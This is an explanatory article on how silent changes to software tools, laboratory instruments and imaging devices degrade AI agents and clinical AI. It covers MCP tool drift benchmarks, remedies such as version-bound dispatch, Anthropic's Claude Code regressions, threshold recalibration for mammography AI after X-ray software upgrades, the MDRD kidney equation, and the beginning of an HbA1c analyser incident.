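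In a test with a made-up tool, GPT-5.6-sol wrote calls that left out the recipient. While each call waited for permission, an update changed the default recipient. The server sent a notice that its tool list had changed, but the agent software kept the calls as written, and all 12 took effect under the new default.

Tools change often enough that it matters whether agents notice. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the release histories of 515 MCP servers. By the latest release, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the original releases and removed 22.1%.

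### Error messages and wrong values

If a tool changes after the model has read its description, what the tool returns may be the agent's only clue. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested whether agents use that clue in simulated systems for tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. A program between the agent and its tools caused one fault per run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed argument or a wrong value. A wrong value could be a number 20 to 60% off or a list with one item missing.

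A separate language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This second model was not told which runs contained a fault, and its judgments matched a human's on 86% of a sample.

The detection rates given earlier, 91.3% for error messages and 58.8% for wrong values, include some lucky objections, because agents also objected to 26.8% of correct results. If agents object to wrong values by luck at the same rate, they caught only (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), or 44%, of the wrong values they would not have questioned anyway. The same calculation gives 88% for error messages.

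The false alarms also make an agent's objections hard to use. Suppose one tool result in 100 is wrong. Out of 10,000 results, the agent would object to 59 of the 100 wrong ones and to about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about 2% of its objections would point to a real fault.

Agents noticed all three kinds of fault that produced an error message at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though these faults call for different responses. This suggests that the agents were reacting to the message itself. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare the result with what it already knows.

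Models that reason at length before answering were no better at this. They treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but did not recover more often. Telling agents to check after every call whether the result was as expected didn't help either. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6% with that instruction, though this test covered only two variants of Claude Haiku 4.5. All six models in the study are well behind today's best, so the exact rates may be out of date.

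*AgentCheck* found the same weakness in five other agents. The best agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 29 of the 40 scenarios with faulty data but no error message, and the weakest passed 13. In one scenario, a user asked for the current population of India, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion along with its year. Three agents presented this figure as current, while the other two noticed the date and found a 2024 figure.

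Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. They did not help with out-of-date data, which produce no error to trigger a retry, and the agent's score there went from 4 to 3.

### What a planted fault can prove

An agent that accepts a planted error may have ignored evidence of the error, or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tests do not separate these two cases. It reports 1,191 trials of five models, including GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with faults planted in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

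In one kind of trial, the agent asks the airline's system to change a booking. The system reports success but leaves the booking as it was, which the agent can discover by reading the booking again. In the main analysis of 141 such runs, agents relied on the false report in 101:

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before it first used the report | 17 |
| Only afterwards, for example after telling the customer that the flight had changed | 27 |
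| Never | 57 |

The false report misled an agent in 101 runs, but in only 17 of them had the agent seen contrary evidence. The models differed greatly in how often they checked the booking. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged booking in its 30 runs and accepted the false report every time. GPT-5.6-luna saw it before using the report in all 29 of its runs and accepted the report once.

The interface also affected whether agents checked. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the booking, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs instead of 61, and accepted the false report in all 115 runs instead of 76. A cue to read a particular record seems to work better than a general instruction to check results, perhaps because reading the record gives the agent new information.

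Agents can also miss evidence they have been given. In another kind of trial, the researchers changed a round trip's return date so that it fell before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same reply, yet agents used the wrong return date in all 149 runs.

The 58.8% in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* probably mixes errors that an agent could detect from the task itself with errors that it could not. An agent can tell that a fuel reading is wrong if it exceeds the tank's capacity. If a share price is 20% too low, there may be nothing else in the task to contradict it. Many silent tool changes are like the share price, and even a careful agent would miss them unless it consulted a second source.

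The result of such a test also depends on how the researchers score the answers. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) altered one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester, and compared each altered run with a matching unaltered run. A program checked the answers against the tools' true output, and by this measure the error rate rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it.

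When a panel of three language models scored the same 1,085 pairs, the error rate rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The panel had compared the answers with stored texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which do not contain the right temperature. A team that scored its own agent this way could plant a serious fault, see almost no effect and wrongly conclude that the agent copes well.

### Renamed fields, old examples and added tools

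Sometimes a tool works as before but the text that the model reads about it changes. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested three such changes on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They added examples with old field names to the descriptions, renamed or reordered arguments, and added "distractor" tools whose descriptions overlapped with the right one. This table gives the share of correct calls on 300 requests taken from conversations:

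| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Old examples and other edits to descriptions | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed or reordered arguments | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One distractor tool | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All of these together | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The "before" figures come from separate runs on the same requests and differ by up to a percentage point, so the small drops for edited descriptions and renamed arguments could be noise. The distractor tool accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

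Chattopadhyay and colleagues then added an automatic repair. A program checks whether each call names an available tool and has the required fields in the right form. If not, the program sends the call back to the model with a list of the errors and the tool's current definition. If the tool's name is missing, the model first chooses again from the available tools.

In the main runs, the interface changes broke 22 calls that the model had previously got right, and the repair recovered 19 of them. On a second set of 200 requests, with more severe changes, it recovered 33 of 45. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on the first set and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the second. Asking the model again without listing the errors raised accuracy to only 72.7% and 61.0%. The repair broke no call that had been correct. It used extra tokens equal to between a third and a half of those used by the original calls.

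Results on other models varied. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool's name, and the repair recovered only 1 of the model's 11 broken calls. GPT-4o-mini had lost little before the repair, falling from 86.5% to 84.0%.

This repair worked well in the study because most of the broken calls were malformed. It would not have helped with the GitHub call, because a call without the privacy field is valid in both releases and the program would have found nothing to correct.

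Liu and colleagues tested stronger models on larger changes. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 MCP servers over up to five rounds, with instructions to preserve the original functions. A language model then scored how well agents completed tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding a tool lowered scores the most on average, by almost a full point, while removing one made little difference.

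Updated descriptions also lowered the scores here, by 0.81 points on average. In one example, an agent originally found all the trains between Beijing and Shanghai by entering the city names. After a new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, the agent used that tool, searched only one station in each city and missed the other trains.

Liu and colleagues also tested models on current and older releases of real servers, and the models scored 4% to 12% lower on the older ones. They take this as support for their simulated results, but it means that scores rose from the older releases to the current ones. The tasks may have favoured the current releases, because the researchers designed them around those releases' tools. The agents also started each task afresh, so a lower score shows that a version was harder to use, not that an agent failed to notice a change.

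### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | GitHub's privacy default | Git tool with an unchanged description | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| State important arguments | Prevents the harm | No help | Knowing which arguments matter |
| Compare hashes of descriptions | Detects the change | Misses it | A stored hash of the old description |
| Fix the version | Prevents the harm | Prevents it, if fixed to the repaired release | Control over which version runs |
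| Repeat stored test requests | Detects it if a test leaves out the field | Detects it if a test uses such an argument | Tests that do no damage |
| Bind each call to a version | Prevents the harm | Prevents it, if bound to the repaired release | Control over where calls go |
| Check the effect afterwards | Detects it after the event | Detects it if somebody looks for the file | A way to read the result |

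Stating an argument takes the least effort of these, and the dependency record can list the arguments that matter. But it works only if the version that receives the call supports the argument. The older Azure release does not use the option for public network access, so a request to turn that access off may not work. Stating arguments also doesn't control which release receives the call. When Kim and Kang used instructions alone to make a model state safe values, 9 of 16 completed calls still reached a release other than the one whose description the model had read.

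A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. Comparing hashes is quick, but users have to store the old ones themselves. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the public MCP registry, which cover 21,643 servers, and found that none of the records contained the tools' definitions.

Fixing a tool's version does not guarantee that its responses stay the same. Over eleven weeks, seven of the 59 tools in *ProbeID* returned different responses although their recorded versions had not changed. These were the three reinstalled tools mentioned earlier, three weather tools with new data, and a tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The distance between the last tool's answers and its stored answers rose from 0.10 to 1.00 within 55 days, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different.

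Stored requests can also help protect an agent while it works. In another *ProbeID* experiment, the researchers replaced some tools with altered copies that had the same descriptions, and wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks. A program that first compared each tool's answers with the stored ones and blocked any that differed reduced this to nine tasks. The remaining wrong values all came from two tools whose test requests did not trigger the altered behaviour, much as typical inputs missed upgrade faults in the work of Chen and colleagues. The benchmark counted every task as a success, with or without the altered tools, so its score would not have revealed the problem.

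### Binding a call to its version

Kim and Kang's remedy is "formation-consistent dispatch". When the model writes a call, the host stores the description, the arguments and the exact version of the server behind them. A gateway then sends the call only to that version. If the operator has withdrawn that version, the gateway can use only a replacement that the host approved for that call when the model wrote it.

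Before approving a replacement release of a tool, a program works out from the source code what the call would do in that release. If a GitHub call omits the privacy field, the older release, 1.3.0, would create a public repository, so the program refuses it. The program accepts 1.3.0 if the call explicitly asks for a private repository.

Kim and Kang compared this with simpler policies on six calls that a model had written, and someone had approved, under release 1.4.0. Three specified that the repository should be private, and three left the field out. They then withdrew 1.4.0, so only 1.3.0 could run the calls.

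| Policy | Calls stating "private" completed | Calls without the field completed | Calls needing new approval | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning: run only on the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Refuse the older release for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Allow the older release for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Decide call by call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

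Exact pinning was safe, but it stopped three calls that would have done what the user wanted. The model had to write them again, and someone had to approve them again. The test repeated two calls three times each, so it doesn't show how much work a call-by-call decision saves in practice. If 100 calls were waiting and only two depended on a changed default, exact pinning would send all 100 back for approval instead of just those two.

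An operator can often avoid this problem by keeping the old version running until the waiting calls have finished. That is a poor option if the operator is withdrawing the version because of a security fault, such as the one that let DBHub alter a read-only database.

Deciding call by call has its own drawbacks. An expert first has to describe how the relevant part of each tool's code works. Kim and Kang's descriptions of four tools covered 29 of 32 official releases without revision, and the other three needed human review because the developers had reorganised the code. On a single machine, the checks took less than a millisecond. On a group of three servers, they added about 10 milliseconds to a single request, and with 32 requests at a time, the system handled 63% as many requests as an unprotected one.

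A customer of a remote tool usually doesn't have its source code and can't control which copy handles a request. The hospital that uses company B's drug-interaction tool could not adopt this system unless company B did. The hospital can still state its arguments in each call, repeat its test queries and check results.

### Checking the effect

Checking what a tool call did works whether the cause was a new default, a rollback or a wrong route. It also helps when the agent has already accepted a false report. In 27 of the airline runs, the agent saw the unchanged booking only after relying on the report, and in 26 of them it no longer stood by the report at the end. But the check can come too late to prevent harm. The agent might already have told the customer that the flight had changed, and a stranger can copy a public repository before anyone makes it private.

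The order of the steps can limit this damage. An agent putting code in a private repository can create an empty one, read its privacy setting in a separate call and upload the code only if the repository is private. Because agents differ so much in whether they check, the host's software should do it automatically.

The check also has to use information that the change has not affected. Suppose an update makes a pharmacy tool treat doses as micrograms instead of milligrams. An agent that enters 5 and reads the record back through the same tool will see 5 again, even though the order is now for a thousandth of the intended dose. To notice the change, the agent would have to read the unit along with the number, or look up the order in a different system.

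## Finding the cause and recalibrating

After an alarm, a team has to find out what changed before it can choose a repair. The breast-screening case, in which recalls tripled after the X-ray machines' software was upgraded, is an unusually clear example of how to do this.

### Four machines and one software upgrade

de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, ran a commercial AI system called Mia on 55,916 screening examinations from the Grampian region. The images dated from April 2016 to March 2019, so Mia had no influence on anyone's care. They came from five X-ray machines of the same make and model.

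Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1. Its maker, Kheiron, had set a recall threshold of 0.1117 in advance. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but Kheiron had never evaluated it on this model of machine. The researchers gave Kheiron a sample of screens with known outcomes, and Kheiron used it to calculate a local threshold of 0.2938.

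The new threshold exposed a second problem. Mia's monthly recall rate jumped on four of the machines, on a different date for each. The researchers checked the image headers, the part of each file that records how the machine made the image, and found that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
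| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Cancers the first reader caught | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Healthy women the first reader cleared | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The human reader's range is wider after the upgrade, probably because there were fewer women each month. The lowest figure, 2.5%, is seven women out of 282.

These facts rule out most other explanations. Mia stayed on the same version throughout. If the women had become more likely to have cancer, the human reader should have recalled more of them too. A new computer system or a change of staff would have affected all the machines on the same day. That leaves the upgrade, or something else the engineers did on the same visit. The researchers did not establish which feature of version 1.8 was responsible.

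*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as a change in sharpness that people could hardly see. It attributes the jump to software version 1.10, but the original paper clearly gives it as 1.8. A hospital that used the audit to decide which of its machines to check would look for the wrong version.

Kheiron then set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from version 1.7 and 0.4319 for images from version 1.8. On the 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women and caught 277 of 303 cancers, or 91.4%. The first human reader had recalled 5.4% of the women and caught 86.1% of the cancers. With its original threshold, Mia would have caught 21 more cancers but made 16,033 more recalls.

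The 91.4% covers both software versions, so it is weak evidence for the newer threshold. Only 66 of the study's 450 cancers came from after the upgrade. The researchers had to give Kheiron 35 extra cancers from one upgraded machine to make its calculation more stable, which probably left no more than 31 for the test. Sensitivity is very uncertain with so few cases. For example, one machine had 31 cancers in the test set, and its sensitivity of 83.9% has a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 95%.

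The same service later used Mia on live cases. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes this use for 10,889 women screened in 2023. This time the service paused all changes to the X-ray machines during the study. Kheiron had recommended a fresh calibration beforehand, but there was too little time and the approvals were too difficult, so the team used thresholds derived from the old data.

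Mia recalled 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The difference is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. Between the two studies, the machines moved to software version 1.10, Mia went from version 2 to version 3, and the number of cancers found by routine screening rose from 8.0 to 9.7 per thousand women. The overall recall rates can't show how much each change contributed.

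### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the software around the model. The API that other companies' programs use to reach the model was unaffected.

| Change | In force | Who could notice |
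|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of two models who kept the default |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who came back to a session after more than an hour |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Users of three models, one of them new |

Anthropic made the first change because the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company announced this change inside the product, so it was not silent, but most users kept the new default.

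The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session, but a bug made the software delete it again at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. It became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster.

The first two changes overlapped for almost two weeks. On 1 April, a programmer returning from a long break could have been affected by both, while a colleague who had manually chosen high effort and worked without a break would have noticed neither. Together the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first found them hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback.

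The company's own tests did not reproduce the problem either. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on the company's internal systems, and the other, a change in how the program displays reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

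The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any harm. It released the instruction on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched models that day received both. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions and used a wider set of tests to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the length limits.

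This account comes from the company itself and gives no figures for the damage from the first two changes. The 3% figure comes from one of several tests and was reported without a margin of error. A drop in two models is less likely to be chance than a drop in one, but the evidence against the third change is weaker than the evidence against the Scottish upgrade.

The Scottish researchers also had an easier problem than Anthropic. They had one number to follow, a human reader who judged the same images, and a version number in every file, while Anthropic had free-text complaints from people with different models, settings and working habits.

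### Working out which change did it

The two cases suggest a procedure:

1. **Date the shift separately for each machine, version and group of users.** Suppose four equally busy machines each jump from 10% to 30%, one per month. The overall rate goes from 10% to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, which looks like gradual drift.
2. **List everything that changed shortly before.** Suppliers' notices and the dependency record are the place to start, but the team should also read the versions from the components themselves, as the Scottish researchers did.
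3. **Write down whom each change should have affected, and when.** Strike out the ones that don't fit. The bug in Claude Code, for example, can't explain complaints from before 26 March.
4. **Send stored inputs through the present system.** If old images still get their old scores, the cause lies before the point of storage.
5. **Reverse the remaining changes one at a time.** After each reversal, check whether the signal goes back to normal.

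The second step can take a lot of work. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography machines across the UK. Each of the seven models was running two to seven software versions at once. Every manufacturer stored the image-processing settings in a different place, often as a string of letters and numbers without a key. On one manufacturer's machines the string had up to 145 parts, and machines in the same group of software versions could have up to five different combinations of settings. Two machines with similar version numbers may therefore produce different images.

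For the third step, machines that have not changed yet are the best comparison. The effect of an upgrade is

effect = (upgraded after − upgraded before) − (others after − others before)

If recalls rise from 10% to 30% on upgraded machines and from 10% to 12% on the others in the same months, the upgrade accounts for 18 of the 20 percentage points, and something else caused the other 2. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In Grampian, the one machine that kept version 1.7 was a mobile unit, which would have been an imperfect comparison if it served different towns from the upgraded machines.

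A hospital can create such a comparison by asking the engineer to upgrade one machine first. Smaller changes take longer to detect. By the sample-size reasoning used for reagent lots, about 80 screens from each version give a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%, while detecting a rise from 10% to 12% requires about 5,100 from each. Running both versions on the same cases is quicker, where possible.

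Reversing one change at a time can fail when changes interact. Suppose two changes each make an agent fail the same task. Reversing either one leaves the other in place, so the agent still fails and both changes look harmless. Anthropic reported that the instruction to write less caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight runs, and ten changes would take 1,024. It takes fewer runs to undo all the changes and then restore them one by one until the fault returns.

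Mackenzie and colleagues warn that hospitals sometimes cannot reverse a software update on a mammography machine. The hospital then has to rely on comparisons with other machines and on fixes made after the machine produces an image.

### Four places to make a repair

A team can make a correction at any of four points in the chain: the instrument, the processing, the threshold or the model.

| Repair | What the team needs | When it fails |
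|---|---|---|
| Fix the instrument (*m*) | The supplier's help, and a reference or the old version | The supplier can't or won't reverse the change |
| Convert the input (*g*) | The same samples measured both ways | Old and new values do not correspond one to one |
| Move the threshold (*c*) | Recent scores, and enough cases with known outcomes | The change has altered how the model ranks cases |
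| Refit the model (*f*) | Many recent cases with known outcomes | There are too few cases |

Fixing a problem at its source is usually cleanest, because it corrects the value for everyone who uses it. Anthropic did this when it fixed the bug and reversed the other two changes. But the new version may be better for other users. The Scottish readers did at least as well with the upgraded images, so returning to version 1.7 would have helped only the AI.

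Another option is to give the AI less processed data. Mammography machines first produce a raw image and then process it for human viewing, and AI companies mostly train on the processed images. Mackenzie and colleagues see a strong case for training on raw images, which contain more information and change less often. Few hospitals store raw images, so most would have to start doing so.

### Converting the input

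To convert an input, a laboratory measures the same samples with the old and new methods and fits a line. Take the invented blood value with a cut-off of 48, and suppose that a new instrument reads high values too high. Five patients' samples give these results:

| New reading | Old reading | Old reading predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| 38 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| 44 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
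| 50 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| 56 | 53.2 | 53.4 |

The averages are 44 for the new readings and 42.6 for the old. The slope of the least-squares line is

*b* = Σ(new − 44)(old − 42.6) / Σ(new − 44)² = 324/360 = 0.9

and the intercept is 42.6 − 0.9 × 44 = 3. The conversion is therefore

old = 3 + 0.9 × new

A new reading of 50 becomes 48, which is the cut-off. Subtracting the average difference of 1.4 from every result would be simpler but less accurate. It would turn a new reading of 49.5 into 48.1, a positive result, while the line gives 47.6, which is below the cut-off.

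This example uses five samples to keep the arithmetic short, but a laboratory would use many more, including plenty near the cut-off. The line is unreliable outside the range of the samples, here 32 to 56. Ordinary least squares also treats the new readings as free of random scatter, which makes the line slightly too flat. Laboratories often use Deming regression instead because it allows for scatter in both sets of readings.

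A fitted line cannot restore information that one of the methods never recorded. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied an ultrasound technique that measures how stiff a breast lump is from the speed of a wave through it, in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*. They had measurements from both the old and the new software for 385 patients. The average speed rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second, partly because the new software has a wider range and measures very stiff lumps better.

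The researchers had trained several models on data from the old software. On the new measurements, the AUC of two models rose, from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934, while that of a third fell from 0.894 to 0.847. Converting the new speeds back to the old scale might have restored the third model's performance but lost the improvement in the other two. A team with several models on the same input may therefore need a different repair for each. Even the improved models may have needed new thresholds, which the AUC would not show.

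### The kidney equation that went from 186 to 175

Kidney medicine offers a well-documented case of a model rewritten for a changed input. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine in the blood. One widely used formula came from a trial called Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD):

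GFR = 186 × creatinine^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203)

Creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre, and the formula multiplies the result by 0.742 for women and by 1.212 for Black patients.

Laboratories then began to standardise their creatinine tests against a reference method. The National Kidney Foundation's *MDRD Study Equation* reports that this lowered creatinine values by 5%. In the old formula, a lower creatinine produces a higher GFR, so patients' kidneys would have appeared to improve when only the test had changed.

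Levey, Coresh and colleagues (2006), in *Using Standardized Serum Creatinine Values*, describe the repair. The trial's blood samples dated from 1988 to 1994, and the laboratory measured them again in 2004 on the same instrument. It then calibrated that instrument against a method traceable to the US national standards institute. An old value is the new value divided by 0.95, so the formula becomes

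186 × (creatinine/0.95)^(−1.154) = 186 × 0.95^1.154 × creatinine^(−1.154)

Since 0.95^1.154 is 0.943, the constant changes from 186 to 175, which is the figure in the 2006 paper. The exponents stay the same.

For a 60-year-old man who is not Black and whose creatinine is 1.30 on the old test, the old formula gives a GFR of 59.8. That is just below 60, the limit doctors use to define chronic kidney disease if the low value lasts for three months. The standardised test reads 1.235 for the same blood. With the old constant his GFR would then be 63.5, and with the new one it is 59.7.

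A new constant was enough because the two tests differed by a fixed percentage. If the conversion had been something like 3 + 0.9 × new, no single constant could have corrected for the change, and the laboratory would have had to convert each value before using the formula.

In the trial's 1,628 patients, 90% of the revised estimates were within 30% of the measured GFR. The formula was derived from these same patients' data, so the percentage may be lower in other patients.

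Levey and colleagues could not do the same for an older formula, Cockcroft–Gault, because nobody still had the original blood samples. They tried multiplying its output by 0.8 instead, which raised the share of estimates within 30% of measured kidney function from 60% to 83%. But the factor of 0.8 combines the difference between creatinine tests with differences in the patients and in how kidney function was measured, so they recommend it only for patients like those in the trial. Teams that run AI systems have a similar reason to keep raw inputs, which they can reprocess when a tool changes.

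The MDRD formula has since gone out of use for other reasons. The US kidney institute's page *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference* lists it among earlier equations, and the University of Washington's *Glomerular Filtration Rate (GFR) Estimate by MDRD 4-Variable Equation* now uses 2021 formulas that leave out race.

### When a new threshold is not enough

Moving the threshold is often the quickest repair, and it works perfectly if the change has shifted every score without altering their order. When a model has several inputs, a change to one of them may alter the order. Suppose a model adds two blood values, A and B, and flags totals of 100 or more. One patient has an A of 80 and a B of 20, and another has an A of 20 and a B of 80, so both are at the threshold. If a new reagent raises A by 10%, their totals become 108 and 102. A new threshold of 105 would flag only the first patient, although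 their risk is the same.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system on 22,673 mammograms from three kinds of machine in a Swiss screening programme. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. For all the machines together, the sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy women not flagged) was highest at a threshold of 23.

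| Machine | Cancers | Best threshold | Sensitivity at 23 | Sensitivity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 37 | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 30 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 16 | 65.7% | 77.1% |

Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly raised the total number of cancers caught. But on the Philips machine, the AI still caught only just over three quarters of the cancers, while radiologists had caught 94.3%. Blum and colleagues suspect the developer trained the system on too few images from that machine. They suggest that a screening programme may have to stop using the AI on some machines.

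The evidence against the Philips machine is weaker than it looks. At its own threshold, its average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6%, slightly below the 86.8% and 87.7% for the other two machines, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. A threshold below 16 would have caught at least as many cancers but flagged more healthy women. The data included too few cancers to set the thresholds on one part and test them on another, so all the results at separate thresholds are probably a little too good.

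If no threshold works, the team has to refit the model. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 papers on how to do this and describe three levels of effort. The lightest is recalibration of the model's output:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The intercept *a* corrects risks that are generally too high or too low, and the slope *b* corrects risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% actually have a risk of 10%, and the slope needs no correction, *a* is −0.81. A prediction of 50% then becomes 31%.

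Recalibration doesn't change the ranking as long as *b* is positive. For a yes-or-no decision, it has the same effect as a new threshold, but it also corrects the percentage that a doctor reads. The next level, revision, re-estimates the weight of each input, which could fix the example with A and B. The third, extension, adds new inputs. Binuya and colleagues found much less guidance for machine-learning models than for traditional regression.

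For image models, refitting may mean retraining on images from the new machine or software, and these can be scarce. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a UK collection of mammograms in which one software configuration of an older Hologic machine accounts for 45.8% of the studies. Version 1.8 on the newer model, the one in the Scottish study, accounts for 2.5%, or 1,015 studies.

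### Repairs that do harm

One danger is correcting the same error twice. Suppose a hospital converts its blood values with the line 3 + 0.9 × new, and some months later the manufacturer fixes the instrument without announcing it. A correct reading of 48, the cut-off, now becomes 46.2. Only people with a true value of 50 or more test positive, and nearly half of those who should are missed. Similarly, a laboratory that used the constant 175 in the kidney formula and also divided creatinine by 0.95 would get estimates 6% too low. A patient with a correct GFR of 63 would get 59.

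The risk is greatest when different people control different parts of the chain. Each correction should therefore have an entry in the dependency record listing the fault it corrects, the versions it applies to and the person who can remove it. The software can also apply a correction only to inputs from the affected version, as the two Scottish thresholds require. After any repair, the team should measure some paired samples again to confirm that the difference has gone and has not reversed.

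A team can also mistake a real change in patients for an instrument fault and wrongly correct for it. Suppose sicker patients arrive and raise the average blood value by 2, as much as the faulty reagent lot did. If the team raises the cut-off to 50, the rate of positives returns to its old level and the chart of alerts looks normal, but 68 people in every thousand who need treatment no longer receive it.

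*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a decision of this kind that Google's team had to make in its trial at two London screening services. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. Outcomes were not yet available, so the team used the recall rate as a stand-in and aimed to keep the AI's rate no more than 2 percentage points above the human one. With new thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, and the human rate was 4.7% at both services.

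Comparing the AI with people who read the same images is safer than restoring last year's rate, because a real rise in cancer should raise both rates. But the human readers had also become stricter since 2016, the year most of the data behind the original thresholds came from. Cancer was also more common in the weeks after the adjustment than before it, so some of the remaining recalls may have been justified. In a live service, a team that sets a threshold this way should check it again once the outcomes are known.

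Waiting for outcomes leads to the third danger, fitting on too few cases. If a new threshold catches 18 of 20 cancers, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, the range is 85% to 94%. Binuya and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that checking a model takes at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, and some papers recommend 200 of each. The Grampian service found about 12 cancers a month across all its machines, so it would need eight months to collect 100, and the next upgrade may arrive before then.

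Hospitals with the same software version could pool their cases. De Vries and colleagues argued in the 2023 study that many screening centres lack the data or the skills to reset thresholds themselves, and that national datasets could help. Paired inputs are another way to deal with the shortage, because they don't require any cancers. If a hospital had stored raw images from 1,000 women and the manufacturer processed them with both software versions, each woman would have an old and a new score. The hospital could choose the new threshold that best reproduced the old decisions. Because both sets of scores come from the same women, a real change in patients could not distort the result.

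## Correcting results already issued and announcing changes

A recalibration corrects only the results that come after it. Earlier wrong results stay in patients' medical records, and some patients may be taking drugs because of them. The NHS in England faced this problem on a large scale after one model of analyser gave falsely high results on the main blood test for type 2 diabetes.

### The diabetes test that read too high

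The test measures HbA1c, which is haemoglobin with sugar attached. The more sugar there has been in the blood over the past two or three months, the higher the result. A result of 48 millimoles per mole (mmol/mol) or more indicates diabetes, and one from 42 to 47 indicates prediabetes, a raised risk of developing the disease.

The MHRA, the UK's medical devices regulator, first received reports in April 2024 that Trinity Biotech's Premier Hb9210 analyser was reading too high (MHRA, *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser*, 2025). In September 2024, BBC News reported that 11,000 patients faced retesting because of an analyser at Luton and Dunstable Hospital.

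MHRA's *Field Safety Notices* (2024) lists the manufacturer's first warning to customers, dated 30 September, more than five months after the first reports. Freeman (2026), in *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK*, summarises this notice and the two that followed:

- On 30 September, Trinity Biotech said it had received eight complaints. It was investigating the calibrators and "carryover", in which traces of one sample contaminate the next. It did not expect serious harm, because HbA1c is not the only test that doctors use to monitor blood sugar.
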